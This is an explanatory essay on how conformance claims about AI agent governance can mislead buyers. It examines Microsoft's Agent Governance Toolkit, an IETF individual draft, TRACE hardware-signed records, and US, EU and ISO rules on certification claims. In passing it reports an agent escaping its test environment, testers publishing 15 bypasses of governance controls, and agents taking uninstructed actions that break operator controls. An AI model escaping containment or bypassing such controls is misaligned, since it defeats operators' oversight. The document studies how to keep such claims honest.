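# Preventing misleading conformance claims in AI safety and agent governance standards

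## What a conformance claim says and how it can mislead

A conformance claim is a public statement that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard, sometimes at a named level. Such claims appear on kettles, bicycle helmets and organic eggs, and developers now make them about AI agents, which are language models fitted with tools that let them do things like send email, edit files and pay invoices. Few companies that buy an agent can inspect it, so they look for a sign that somebody has limited what it can do. Those limits are mostly in a governance layer, the software around the agent that checks, permits, blocks and records its actions. Standards for agent governance set requirements for that layer, or for the organisation that runs the agent, and a developer that claims conformance is telling buyers it has met them.

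### Who knows what

Suppose a furniture retailer wants to buy an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds. The developer selling the agent is the claimant. It knows the product best, including which failures turned up in testing, which settings the tests used, and what has changed since. The standard owner is the body that writes the standard and may control how others use the standard's name. Its staff know what each requirement is for and which requirements nobody has found a way to test, but they have probably never seen this product.

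If an independent certifier took part, its auditors know what they examined, how many days they spent, and what they decided to let pass, but they saw only what the developer showed them. An accreditor may oversee the certifier. It can compare the certifier's work with that of competing certifiers, but it rarely looks at products.

Only the retailer knows what the agent will be doing and how much a wrong refund costs. To judge whether the product suits that job, it would also need some of what the others know, but it usually gets only one line on a web page.

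### The vocabulary

Most of the terms come from ISO/IEC 17000, an international vocabulary standard. Its central term is attestation. *Attestation*, a glossary page from the European data-infrastructure association Gaia-X, reproduces the definition: issuing a statement, based on a decision, "that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated." A note to the definition adds that this assurance does not, by itself, amount to a contractual or legal guarantee, so buyers are mistaken if they treat a certificate alone as a warranty.

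It matters a good deal who does the checking. If the seller of a used car checks its brakes, that is first-party assessment. If the buyer checks them, it is second-party assessment, and if a garage with no stake in the sale checks them, it is third-party assessment. A seller who checks the brakes and then advertises the car with "brakes checked, all good" is making a self-attestation, a claim that rests on the claimant's own assessment (formally, a supplier's declaration of conformity). The ISO vocabulary has no special word for a buyer's attestation.

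Certification is the third-party kind, as when the garage issues a roadworthiness certificate. IAF's *What is certification?* (2021) gives the business examples people are most likely to have seen, ISO 9001 and the environmental standard ISO 14001. Both cover how an organisation runs itself, so a company can hold an ISO 9001 certificate for quality management and still sell faulty kettles. The IAF, a worldwide association of accreditation bodies, closed on 1 January 2026, and its successor is Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated.

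Accreditation is one level further up. The Standards Portal, an American reference site, defines it as formal recognition by an authoritative body that someone is competent to carry out specific tasks. In the car example, the transport authority examines the garage, not the car, and approves it to run roadworthiness tests.

A claim's scope is exactly what somebody checked, such as this car, on this date, without the trailer. For an agent, it means the product, version, configuration, organisational unit and period. A profile is a named set of requirements for one kind of product or use, just as motorcycles and buses face different roadworthiness tests. A badge is a mark that stands for a claim, like a windscreen sticker, though some standard owners also use the word for an extra set of requirements on top of a profile.

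An assurance level grades how thoroughly someone checked a claim, but it is easy to misread as a grade of how well the product protects people. A higher level means only that there is better evidence for the claim. A mechanic who takes the wheels off learns more about the brakes than one who drives round the block, but the closer inspection doesn't make the brakes work better.

### Six ways to mislead

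A claim can leave a buyer with a wrong belief in at least six ways.

- It is false. A developer announces that its agent passed the whole conformance suite (the tests that an implementation must pass before anyone may make the claim), having quietly dropped the eleven tests it failed.
- It is true of a narrower scope than the reader assumes. The tests covered the agent in read-only mode, and the retailer runs it with permission to issue refunds.
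- It cites a level and omits the profile. "Level 3" turns out to be level 3 of the profile for internal chat assistants, which has no requirements about payments.
- It names a level that nobody can test. The developer claims the level for agents that "resist manipulation by other agents", for which no test exists.
- It has expired or concerns an older version. The certificate dates from March, and in June the developer replaced the underlying model.
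- Its wording suggests a check that never happened. The product page calls the agent "aligned with" a security standard, which means that an employee read the standard and filled in a spreadsheet.

Only the false claim is a plain lie. A claim with a narrow scope or a missing profile can be entirely accurate, and an outdated claim was true when the developer made it. If a claim cites an untestable level, no one can show whether it is true, so it is fairly safe to make.

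Vague terms such as "aligned," "ready" and "compliant" are easiest to judge against the ISO definition of attestation. An attestation needs specified requirements, a demonstration that the product meets them, and a decision by someone who reviewed that demonstration. Calling a product "aligned" or "ready" doesn't imply any of these. "Compliant" is harder to judge because some companies use it after a full independent audit and others after only a meeting, and a buyer can't tell which from the word.

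### The standards in circulation in late 2026

The value of a conformance claim about an agent also depends on the kind of document it refers to, and these documents vary enormously. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) lists ISO, IEEE, OASIS, the OpenID Foundation, the Linux Foundation and the ITU-T among the bodies working on some part of AI, and says that new groups and specifications seem to appear almost weekly.

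Formal international standards are the slowest to write and carry the most weight. Examples are ISO/IEC 42001 (how an organisation manages its AI), ISO/IEC 23894 (AI risk) and IEEE 7001 (testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems). *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) places such standards in its second layer, below laws. The lower layers are, in order, assessment procedures, the tools and metrics for carrying them out, and certification.

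The framework shows how a standard can exist without a procedure for assessing conformance to it. A requirement with no such procedure is at the untestable level in the list above. Agarwal and Nene do find some published procedures, including ones for classification accuracy and for the robustness of neural networks and image recognition, but none of those they list deals with agents built on language models.

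Governments have so far produced more guidance than standards. In the United States, the work falls to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Under its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (February 2026), NIST plans to hold technical meetings, look for gaps and write voluntary guidelines, and industry would then lead on the standards. The initiative also covers open protocols for agents and research into agent authentication and security evaluation.

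Work on agent identity has advanced the most, though not very far. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft concept paper, also came out in February. Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), the listing for a conference talk on 10 November, reports that the draft drew over 600 formal responses but still describes the demonstration project that should follow as "planned". The second post in NIST's blog series on the subject, Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026), appeared on 27 October.

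*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), also published in the autumn, sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. The practices cover incidents in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that break its operator's controls. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences against them, intended to give later standards a common language. The draft is open for comment until 18 December. A vendor that advertises a "NIST-compliant" agent is therefore referring to voluntary guidance, drafts and a plan.

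In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "AI" (Giella, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, 2026), so anyone looking for these documents should search for both terms. NIST's centre for this work, formerly CAISI, is now CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

In an industry certification scheme, a company or trade association writes the requirements, then either certifies products itself or licenses others to do it. This can be much quicker than the ISO route. The standard owner may also earn money each time somebody makes a claim, which is a reason to ask who checks the certifiers.

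Open-source specifications are free for anyone to read and implement, and sometimes come with working code and tests. ACGP, a specification for agent governance, and Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit are examples. Outsiders can inspect any tests that are included, but that doesn't establish that a particular product passed them.

### Internet-Drafts, and one called "AI Governance Verified"

An Internet-Draft can look like the most official kind of document, even though it has the least backing. It is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which is responsible for many of the internet's core protocols. Anyone may submit one, and posting it does not mean the IETF has endorsed it. A draft lasts at most six months unless its author renews it.

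Some drafts do belong to an IETF working group, which means that participants have formally taken on the problem. Flanagan describes two such groups relevant to AI. Web Bot Auth is working on cryptographic authentication for automated visitors to websites, and AIPREF on a way for publishers to state how AI systems may use their content. Even AIPREF has a narrow scope, since it does not try to determine whether an AI system respected the publisher's wishes, and a crawler could read them correctly and then ignore them.

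Other drafts, such as Hillier's *AI Governance Verified* (2026), have an author but no group. Joel Hillier works at a company called Certisyn. The IETF's public tracker lists his document as an individual draft with no RFC stream, so it is not on any route to becoming an RFC, the form in which the IETF publishes finished documents. The current version is dated 12 August 2026 and expires on 13 February 2027. A standard notice at the front warns readers not to cite Internet-Drafts except as "work in progress". The notice also states that the author submitted the draft "in full conformance with the provisions of BCP 78 and BCP 79". These are the IETF's rules on copyright and patents, so the statement is less impressive than it sounds.

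A reader who skipped the notice would have trouble guessing any of this, because Hillier calls the document a standard throughout, and every attestation under it must state conformance to "this standard, version 1.0".

The scheme itself has a good deal of detail. A company supplies evidence in eight areas, among them its inventory of AI systems, access control, logging and incident response. An "issuing partner" compares the company's claims with the evidence and issues a record, and a digital fingerprint of that record goes onto a public ledger. The partner must be independent of the company for that engagement and can't be the firm that installed or operates the systems. Each area gets one of three levels:

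| Level | What it is supposed to reflect | Minimum period of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Documented | Policies, an inventory and an accountable owner exist | 3 months |
| Operational | The company uses its controls, reviews them and handles exceptions | 6 months |
| Adversarial-ready | Governance holds up under attack, misuse and supplier failure | 12 months |

Parts of this would help a buyer, who could answer most questions about scope and age by opening the full record. The record has to state the period it covers, the level for each area and which AI systems the company was running at the end of the period. If the issuing partner revokes it, the revocation and the class of reason stay attached. Hillier also rules out partial conformance, so a company cannot claim conformance for only its best three areas.

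The short version of the claim gives an overall level, which is the lowest of the eight "unless otherwise asserted". That exception seems to allow a headline level higher than that of the weakest area. Hillier describes the attestations as "independently reconstructable" but puts the scoring method outside the document, so an outsider could not redo the scoring from the draft alone. The levels also differ in what they require. Only the top level requires companies to confirm, in real time, that an agent under evaluation stays inside its test environment. Hillier included this requirement citing a case in which an agent escaped and ran code on outside systems. Companies at the lower two levels need only record how they contain their tests.

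Readers can also mistake what the record is about. The draft covers an organisation's governance of AI, and Hillier states that it "does not address the correctness or safety of the AI Systems being governed". If our furniture retailer saw "AI Governance Verified: Adversarial-ready" on a vendor's home page, it would probably think the refund agent can withstand a determined fraudster. But the record behind those words would mostly concern the vendor's controls and paperwork, under a document that anyone could have submitted.

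### Four positions

There are four main proposals for keeping claims like this one honest. The first would let developers keep attesting to their own products, provided that anyone can rerun the tests and that false claims carry a legal penalty. The second is independent certification, in which an outside body checks the product and an accreditor checks that body. The third would have the standard's owner withhold any level that nobody can yet test, so that developers cannot claim it. The fourth would replace badges with specific statements that a buyer can check, such as "version 4.2 asks a person before any refund above 200 euros".

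## The case for self-attestation backed by public tests and legal penalties

People who favour self-attestation tend to start from the burden that audits place on small companies. A two-person company can build a decent refund agent in a few months. If it has to hire an auditor before claiming that the agent meets a standard, it will probably put off the audit or ignore the standard, while a large competitor can simply pay for one. Supporters would let the small company test its own product and announce the result the same day, with public tests and legal penalties to discourage false claims.

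Part of the argument for self-attestation is about cost. Wasi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, warn that technical standards can turn into trade barriers when large firms capture them or when compliance costs more than small firms can afford. They want open standards that firms can implement cheaply. Their own proposal is a machine-readable label for AI risks, not self-attestation, but their concern about cost applies equally to audits.

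Self-attestation can also keep up with frequent releases, because a developer can rerun a test suite on each one. Microsoft published at least six releases of the .NET version of its Agent Governance Toolkit between 2 April and 29 May 2026. An auditor who spent those two months on the first release would have certified a version at least five releases out of date.

Supporters also think outsiders make good inspectors. Rubinlake's consultancy note *Agent Governance Toolkit* mentions independent security testers who read the toolkit's code and published 15 ways to bypass its controls. An auditor bound by a confidentiality agreement might have found the same 15 but reported them only to the client.

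### How a claim works in Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is the most detailed example of this approach for agents. *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents it as an open-source governance layer in seven packages, which developers can adopt one at a time. Microsoft calls agent governance "too important to be controlled by any single vendor" and hopes to hand the project to a foundation, but it had not done so when Rubinlake wrote its note. In the meantime, Microsoft writes the specifications and tests, keeps the register of claims, and makes several of the claims itself.

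Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* defines three levels, each of which includes everything in the one below.

| Level | What it adds | Test files |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Checking every action against policy, and a log that exposes tampering | 2 |
| Standard | Cryptographic identity for agents, limits on delegation, control of connected tools | 4 more |
| Advanced | Isolation of running agents, and signing keys locked in hardware | 3 more |

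At Baseline, the software must intercept every tool call, with no way to bypass it, and must always reach the same decision for the same input and policy. It may allow, deny or modify the call, or choose STEP_UP or DEFER, either of which can send the call to a person for approval. If the policy check crashes, the software must deny the call. Each log entry includes a digital fingerprint of the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next one.

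Standard mainly covers which agent is acting and on whose authority. Each agent gets a cryptographic key for Ed25519, a signature method, and must prove its identity before other agents deal with it. An agent that delegates a job can't pass on more trust than it has. The policy must also cover every tool the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools.

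Microsoft intends the Advanced level for cases where a regulator or business partner cannot trust the company operating the agent. The signing key must be stored in protected hardware, such as a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that even the machine's administrator should be unable to read. This level therefore adds both more protection and better evidence of that protection, which buyers already find easy to confuse.

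To make a claim, a developer goes through three steps:

1. It runs the test files for its chosen level and confirms that all the tests pass.
2. It links to the results, usually the log of an automated test run. If the product is proprietary, it may show them only to the project's maintainers under a confidentiality agreement.
3. It opens a pull request, which is a proposed edit that the maintainers can accept or refuse, to add itself to a file called ADOPTERS.md. The entry should give the organisation, the implementation, the level, the evidence link and a contact.

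The developer also needs at least one deployment (an evaluation counts), a named contact, and a promise to follow the project's process for reporting security flaws. For Advanced, it must also supply three pieces of evidence that together are much harder to fake than a screenshot of passing tests: a measurement from the protected hardware, taken in a production or staging run; an anonymised excerpt from the audit log with at least one STEP_UP or DEFER decision; and proof that the signing key never left the hardware.

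Public tests do not always let outsiders check a claim. Claimants with proprietary products can keep their results private, and outsiders may not have access to the product they want to test. If the refund agent runs on the developer's own servers, for example, the furniture retailer might download all nine files and still be unable to test it. Under Microsoft's instructions, as written, users install Microsoft's own Python packages and run the tests from there, with no separate procedure for testing another implementation. A newcomer who followed these instructions exactly would get passing results for Microsoft's code.

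The register records less than the claim procedure implies. The tables in Microsoft's *Adopters* have columns for details such as industry, use case and start date, but none for the conformance level or test evidence. The conformance page lists the levels of four outside organisations, two at Standard and two at Baseline, but it also has no column for evidence. Provedit, one of the two at Standard, is in the register's section for evaluations and pilots. The rules permit that, but a buyer who saw "Standard" would probably assume it meant something already in use in a business.

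### Microsoft's claims about its own products

In June 2026, the conformance page listed Microsoft's .NET and TypeScript versions at Standard. That level covers six specifications: policy engine, audit, identity, tool gateway, messages between agents, and framework adapter. Microsoft named tests for three of them in the TypeScript entry and only two in the .NET entry. Neither entry included the audit tests, which are part of Baseline, the lowest level. The tests named therefore didn't show that either version met even Baseline.

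The table may just be abbreviated, and the missing tests may exist somewhere. But the .NET entry has a second problem. The Standard level requires Ed25519 keys. According to Microsoft's notes for version 4.0.0, released on 29 May, the .NET version uses ECDSA P-256 keys, while the versions in other languages use Ed25519, so keys are not yet interchangeable between .NET and the others. Microsoft's documentation site also describes native Ed25519 signing as a gap in the .NET version. ECDSA P-256 is a respectable method and using it does not make the product unsafe, but it does not meet the level's requirement.

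The suite also has no test file for the protocol that governs messages between agents, which Standard requires. Microsoft describes the suite as nine test files, one for each specification, but the site menu on its *Changelog* page lists ten specifications. Unless another file covers this protocol, a developer could pass every test named for Standard without anyone checking that its agents sign their messages.

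Something similar happened when Microsoft graded the toolkit against the Cloud Security Alliance's Agentic Trust Framework. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) gives a total of 18 requirements fully met and 7 partly met, which the conformance page shortens to "25/25 requirements". The assessment's total also doesn't match the item-by-item list, which has six partly met requirements, not seven.

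These errors look like the result of different people updating several documents at different times, not fraud. Microsoft labels the assessment as internal and publishes the gaps, and Microsoft's *Compliance* invites readers to open a public report if the software doesn't match a claim. In favor of self-attestation, anyone with a web browser can see these errors, which isn't true of errors in most audit reports. But the standard's owner made them on its own pages, about its own products. Microsoft's procedure does not require anyone to compare the level in a claim with the tests behind it, and a small vendor's entry is likely to get less attention than Microsoft's.

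### Other schemes, from a pasted badge to a trademark

BASIS is an open standard for agent trust and governance from the company Vorion. Vorion's *BASIS conformance* tells developers to run the test suite, compute a fingerprint of the resulting report, and publish both. A reader can use the fingerprint to detect any later change to the report, but not to tell whether the developer edited the report before computing the fingerprint or ran the tests on a different product.

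Vorion also lets developers claim conformance to any subset of the standard's 16 factors, so a badge reading "BASIS-conformant" could mean one factor or all 16. Hillier's draft rightly forbids such partial claims. The directory is meant for prototypes, academic work and open-source projects. Vorion directs developers who want something suitable for enterprise or regulated use to a paid certification service, so even the standard's owner doesn't expect self-attestation to be enough for every use.

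The ATF protocol (a different ATF from the Cloud Security Alliance's) has three tiers, with 6, 14 and 40 rules, and a public set of 66 test cases. The tests sensibly include bad inputs that the software must reject with the right error. After running the tests, and before registering, the developer adds a badge to the project's front page by copying in a line of text. The badge isn't linked to any test result, so anybody can display it without running the tests.

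Kubernetes, software for running programs across large groups of machines, has stricter rules. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), part of the Linux Foundation, runs its conformance programme. Vendors test their own products, but they may use the "Certified Kubernetes" marks only for products that have passed all the tests and whose results CNCF has accepted. Kubernetes (2017) also requires products to recertify every year, on the current or previous version. A vendor that uses the marks without an accepted result risks a trademark dispute, which is much simpler to argue than fraud. Microsoft's toolkit has no annual renewal, and claims made under version 1.0 remain valid for the specifications they covered after version 2.0 comes out.

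CNCF has since added a programme for platforms that run AI workloads. CNCF's *New initiative targets cloud native AI portability and reliability across environments* (2025) describes a minimum set of capabilities for running common AI frameworks. A certified platform can therefore run AI software properly, but the certificate doesn't cover what an agent will do on it.

CNCF's AI conformance programme began with less testing than its ordinary Kubernetes certification. In *Published*, Kuo (2025) told the working group in September 2025 that conformance would at first be based on a completed self-assessment questionnaire. According to CNCF's *k8s ai conformance*, vendors must already hold the ordinary certification and then submit a checklist with links to public evidence, which CNCF typically reviews within ten business days. In CNCF's conformance programmes, members may usually display a mark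 if their product meets the specification and they accept the branding rules and standard terms (CNCF, 2025). By March 2026, CNCF was moving the AI programme to automated tests to prove that platforms are AI-ready "rather than just labeled as such" (CNCF, 2026). The wording suggests that the questionnaire had labelled platforms as AI-ready without proving it.

### Records signed by hardware

In all of these schemes, the claimant reports its own results and others have to trust them. The TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) standard is meant to remove the need for that trust. Poireault (2026) reports in *Linux Foundation Introduces TRACE Standard for AI Runtime Evidence* that the confidential computing vendor OPAQUE developed it with support from AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation announced on 25 August 2026 that it would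 provide neutral governance for the specification.

In the version Microsoft describes, the software that enforces the agent's policy runs inside a protected area of the processor. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the code loaded there and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. As the agent works, the software applies the policy and records the tool calls. It then produces a signed record that links the model, the policy version, the hardware measurement and the calls. An entry goes into a public log that accepts additions but no deletions, so nobody can replace the record later without being noticed. A buyer's technician can check the signatures offline and compare the code's fingerprint with the expected one, without relying on the developer's word.

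This would be an improvement for the retailer. In a dispute over a 900-euro refund, it could establish which version of the refund policy was in force and whether the agent called the payment tool, which a badge cannot do.

OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes further in Poireault's report, promising that wide use of TRACE will let people set limits on agents and "prove what they actually did." The promise of proof is too strong, at least for records built on Microsoft's toolkit. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* explains that the toolkit's audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the software allowed it, but does not verify that the action succeeded in the outside world. If the payment tool reported success but the bank rejected the transfer, a signed record would preserve the wrong impression.

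A signature can't make a policy sensible either. Microsoft warns that if a developer forgets to load any policy files, the toolkit allows every action by default, even while the dashboard shows the agent as "governed". A signed record of that session would be authentic, and a buyer would have to look up the policy to discover that it was empty. The records also cover only what passes through the protected software, so a developer could run some sessions through it to show customers and run the rest on ordinary servers.

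TRACE also moves trust to the chip makers and their hardware. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that uses cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD's protected environments. The attack requires physical access to the server. That requirement helps protect against remote hackers, but it offers less protection here because the party making the conformance claim may own the server.

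### What the law punishes

The position also relies on legal penalties. In the United States, section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive commercial practices. Under the Commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their choice. The Commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive. It also considers the overall impression, so a literally true claim can break the law, which means the ban covers more of the six ways to mislead than it would if it applied only to false statements. A developer that advertised "Standard" but left out that it had tested the agent only in read-only mode could therefore violate section 5 even if everything it said was true.

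A companion policy on substantiation, from 1984, requires a company to have a reasonable basis for an objective claim before making it. If the claim mentions a particular kind of proof, such as "passed all nine test files", the company must already have that proof. A developer therefore has to run the tests before announcing conformance. This fits self-attestation rather well, because the test log that supports the public claim is also what the company would have to show the Commission.

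The penalties are weak. For a first deception, the Commission generally gets only an order telling the company to stop. Companies usually face fines, which are more than $50,000 per violation, only if they break that order or a specific rule, or had formal notice that the practice was illegal. A 2021 Supreme Court decision, *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*, also took away the Commission's quickest way to win refunds for customers.

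Companies that sell to the US government face much heavier penalties. Under the False Claims Act, a supplier that knowingly makes a false claim for payment owes three times the government's losses, plus a penalty of roughly $14,000 to $28,000 for each false claim. "Knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, so a manager can't escape liability by choosing not to read the test results. The falsehood must also be material, meaning capable of affecting the decision to pay. An agency that wants this protection should therefore write the conformance requirement into the contract and treat it as a condition of payment.

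The Act also lets a private person bring a case on the government's behalf and usually keep between 15% and 30% of what the government recovers. An engineer who saw a colleague delete failed tests therefore has a financial reason to report something that an outside tester could not easily discover. US prosecutors have already used the Act against contractors that misrepresented their cybersecurity.

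The European Union has made self-attestation part of its law. For most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and education, the provider follows a procedure called internal control, in which no outside body takes part. The provider verifies its own quality management system, checks its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and confirms that its design process and monitoring plans match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. The main exception is biometric systems, whose providers need an outside assessor unless they have applied recognised standards. AI inside products already covered by their own safety laws, such as medical devices, goes through those products' procedures.

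Microsoft's announcement in April gave August 2026 as the start of the high-risk obligations, but the EU has since postponed them through the Digital Omnibus amendments. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Providers that break their obligations face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small and medium-sized companies. A furniture retailer's refund agent would probably not count as high-risk, so its developer would have no declaration to sign.

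Other governments have also mostly chosen self-assessment. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules, guidance and bills in nineteen countries and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. It identifies 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying general-purpose AI. Ninety provide for self-assessment and thirty allow assessment by an independent third party, with some counted in both groups because the instrument offers a choice.

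This shows that self-assessment is normal, but it's weak support for combining it with public tests and legal penalties. Only six of the 136 provisions are in binding law. Schwab and colleagues found that the great majority of the provisions name a type of test without setting a threshold, a benchmark or what would count as failure. A company's claim to have passed a test can hardly be false if the test has no pass mark. So most of these governments have adopted self-assessment without the public tests and legal penalties that are supposed to keep companies honest.

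### How large the penalty has to be

Whether the threat of punishment works depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose that a false claim brings in a gain *G*, that the chance of detection is *p*, and that a company that gets caught loses *F*. Here *F* includes fines, damages, lost customers and any profits it has to hand back. A company that cares only about money will find the lie unprofitable only if

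*p × F > G*

If a false "Standard" claim earns a developer $500,000 in extra profit and 2% of false claims are detected, the penalty must exceed $25 million ($500,000 ÷ 0.02) to make such claims unprofitable on average. These figures are invented, but they show how quickly the required penalty grows as detection becomes rarer.

| Chance of detection | Penalty needed to outweigh a $500,000 gain |
|---|---|
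| 2% | More than $25 million |
| 10% | More than $5 million |
| 25% | More than $2 million |
| 50% | More than $1 million |

Few of the penalties above reach the top row. A supplier that sold the US government $1 million of agent software and sent twelve invoices would owe $3 million in damages and up to about $336,000 in penalties if a court treated the whole price as the government's loss. That would deter a lie that gained the supplier $500,000 only if the chance of detection were about 15% or more. A European company with a turnover of €10 million that counts as small or medium-sized faces a maximum fine of €300,000, which is less than the gain even if detection is certain. A first order from the Federal Trade Commission may lead to little more than legal fees and embarrassment, though the embarrassment could be expensive for a company whose business depends on trust.

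Raising fines does little more to deter small developers, the group self-attestation is supposed to help. A $25 million fine would bankrupt a two-person company worth $2 million, but the founders would lose roughly as much under a $2 million fine. Most small developers are presumably honest, and many would be too proud or too frightened to cheat whatever the odds, but the legal threat gives them little additional reason to be honest.

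The remaining factor is the chance of detection, which public tests can raise. Detection requires somebody to both notice the false claim and be able to prove it false. For a vague claim such as "aligned with" a standard, the chance of that is close to zero, whatever the fine. For "version 4.2 passed these nine files", it could be high if outsiders can get hold of version 4.2. To deter the $2 million company from our $500,000 lie, the chance would have to be above 25%. A standard owner could achieve this by rerunning the tests for a random sample of slightly more than a quarter of all claims, as long as every claimant had to supply a working copy of its product. Microsoft's rules for Baseline and Standard ask for a link to the test results, but not for a copy of the product.

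## The case for independent certification under accreditation

A standard owner that reran the tests for a quarter of all claims would do part of a certifier's job. Supporters of independent certification want someone to do the whole job and check every claim before the developer announces it.

The errors on Microsoft's conformance page are a good argument for independent certification. Microsoft's staff wrote the requirements and had no obvious wish to deceive anyone, yet they listed their .NET version at a level that requires a signature method it doesn't use. People are bad at finding faults in their own work, especially under commercial pressure. An outsider who had to match each requirement to a piece of evidence before certifying the product would probably have caught this error.

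A certifier can also examine evidence that a developer won't publish. A refund agent's logs, for example, contain customers' names and bank details, so the developer has good reason to withhold them from public testers, but an auditor bound by confidentiality can read them.

But certifiers have a commercial incentive to be lenient. The developer chooses and pays the certifier, and an auditor known for failing clients may lose them to a less strict competitor. The allegations against the compliance start-up Delve illustrate this risk. Somebody should therefore check the certifier, which is the purpose of accreditation.

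### From ISO down to the certificate

ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates, and it doesn't let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. An "ISO-certified" badge with the ISO logo on it therefore falsely implies that ISO issued the certification and uses the logo without permission.

Certifiers, which are mostly private companies such as BSI, Bureau Veritas and Amtivo, do the audits and issue the certificates.

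A national accreditor, such as UKAS in Britain, ANAB in the United States or NABCB in India, checks the certifier. Each EU country has a single national accreditor, which may not operate for profit, so a certifier there can't easily choose a lenient one. For certifiers of management systems (the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to run part of itself), the accreditor works from ISO/IEC 17021-1. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026) is the form for an early stage of this work and reproduces the standard clause by clause. The certifier enters which of its documents covers each clause, and NABCB's assessors answer yes or no and add comments. Accreditors also visit certifiers' offices and watch their auditors at work.

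Internationally, accreditors assess each other and agree to accept each other's results. Until the end of 2025 there were two such agreements, one run by the IAF, mainly for certifiers, and one run by ILAC, mainly for laboratories. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) then took over from both bodies. Its single mutual recognition arrangement covers everything the two old ones did, according to IAF (2026). ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation* describes Global ACI as the only international body now managing such arrangements.

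UKAS sums up the aim as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Our furniture retailer in Lyon can rely on an Indian certifier's certificate for a developer in Bangalore, provided that the arrangement covers NABCB's accreditation for that kind of certificate. A genuine certificate may still carry an IAF mark, because accreditations granted under the old agreements remain valid and UKAS told certifiers to keep using the old marks until the new one was available.

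### What a certified company may say

ISO/IEC 17021-1 has strict rules about advertising certification, which NABCB quotes in full. Because the certifier audited an organisation and not its goods, the certifier's mark may not appear on a product or its packaging, or anywhere else that might suggest product conformity.

A company may state on a product's packaging or in its leaflet that its management system is certified. The statement must name the company, the type of system, the standard and the certifier, and it must not imply that the product itself is certified. Packaging means anything that can be removed without the product disintegrating. This definition works for physical goods but is hard to apply to software, so a careful developer would treat anything on the agent's own screens as part of the product.

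The certificate must state the version of the standard, the certificate's effective date, its expiry or renewal date, and its scope, meaning the activities, products and services covered at each site. The certifier's contract must forbid the client from implying that the certificate covers anything outside that scope. If the certifier reduces the scope, the client has to change its advertising, and if the certifier withdraws the certificate, the client has to stop mentioning it.

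Together these rules address most of the six ways to mislead, at least in principle. They also require the certifier to act when a client breaks them, whether by demanding a correction, suspending or withdrawing the certificate, publishing what the client did, or suing. But the certifier chooses which action to take, and may well do no more than politely ask a valued client for a correction.

Product certifiers have their own standard, ISO/IEC 17065. The certifier evaluates the product against a list of requirements, and someone who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to certify it. The certifier may not have designed or made the product, or advised the client on it. If the maker is allowed to keep putting a certification mark on its products, the certifier must check them periodically. The Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, uses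 accredited laboratories in much the same way. A product certificate is closer to what the retailer wants, since the retailer is buying an agent and not a management system.

ISO/IEC 42001, the best-known AI standard that a company can be certified to, is a management-system standard. Its auditors look for an AI policy, assessments of risk and impact, named people in charge, and evidence that the company follows its own procedures. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company writes a statement of applicability explaining which it uses and why it leaves out the others.

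A company could do all this carefully and still release an agent that gives a refund to anyone whose message sounds official enough. The auditors should check whether the company considered that risk and decided what to do about it, but they don't have to check whether the remedy works.

ISO/IEC 42006:2025, which adds rules for certifiers of ISO/IEC 42001, requires them to state on the certificate that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes and services. The mention of services matters because most developers sell their agents as a service.

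Certifiers tell clients how they may describe their certification. NQA rejects "We are ISO certified" and "An ISO 9001 certified company" but accepts "ISO 9001:2015 Certified by NQA". Bureau Veritas lets clients write that they designed, developed or manufactured a product under a management system it has certified. Amtivo's *Rules on Claims You Can Make Regarding Your Certification* reminds clients that they are certified, not accredited. Firms that offer certification can also confuse the two terms. PwC Canada (2026) announced the launch of "ISO 42001 accreditation services" when it meant certification.

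The table applies the rules to three plausible sentences from an invented developer, Corran Software, with an invented certifier, Northgate.

| Marketing sentence | Problem | Permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| "Corran Refunds is ISO 42001 certified." | Northgate audited the company, not the agent | "Northgate has certified Corran Software's AI management system to ISO/IEC 42001:2023, for the development of customer-service agents in Leeds." |
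| "Our ISO-accredited AI keeps your money safe." | Only certifiers and laboratories get accreditation, ISO doesn't grant it, and nobody tested whether the money is safe | "Corran Software developed this agent under an AI management system that Northgate has certified to ISO/IEC 42001:2023." |
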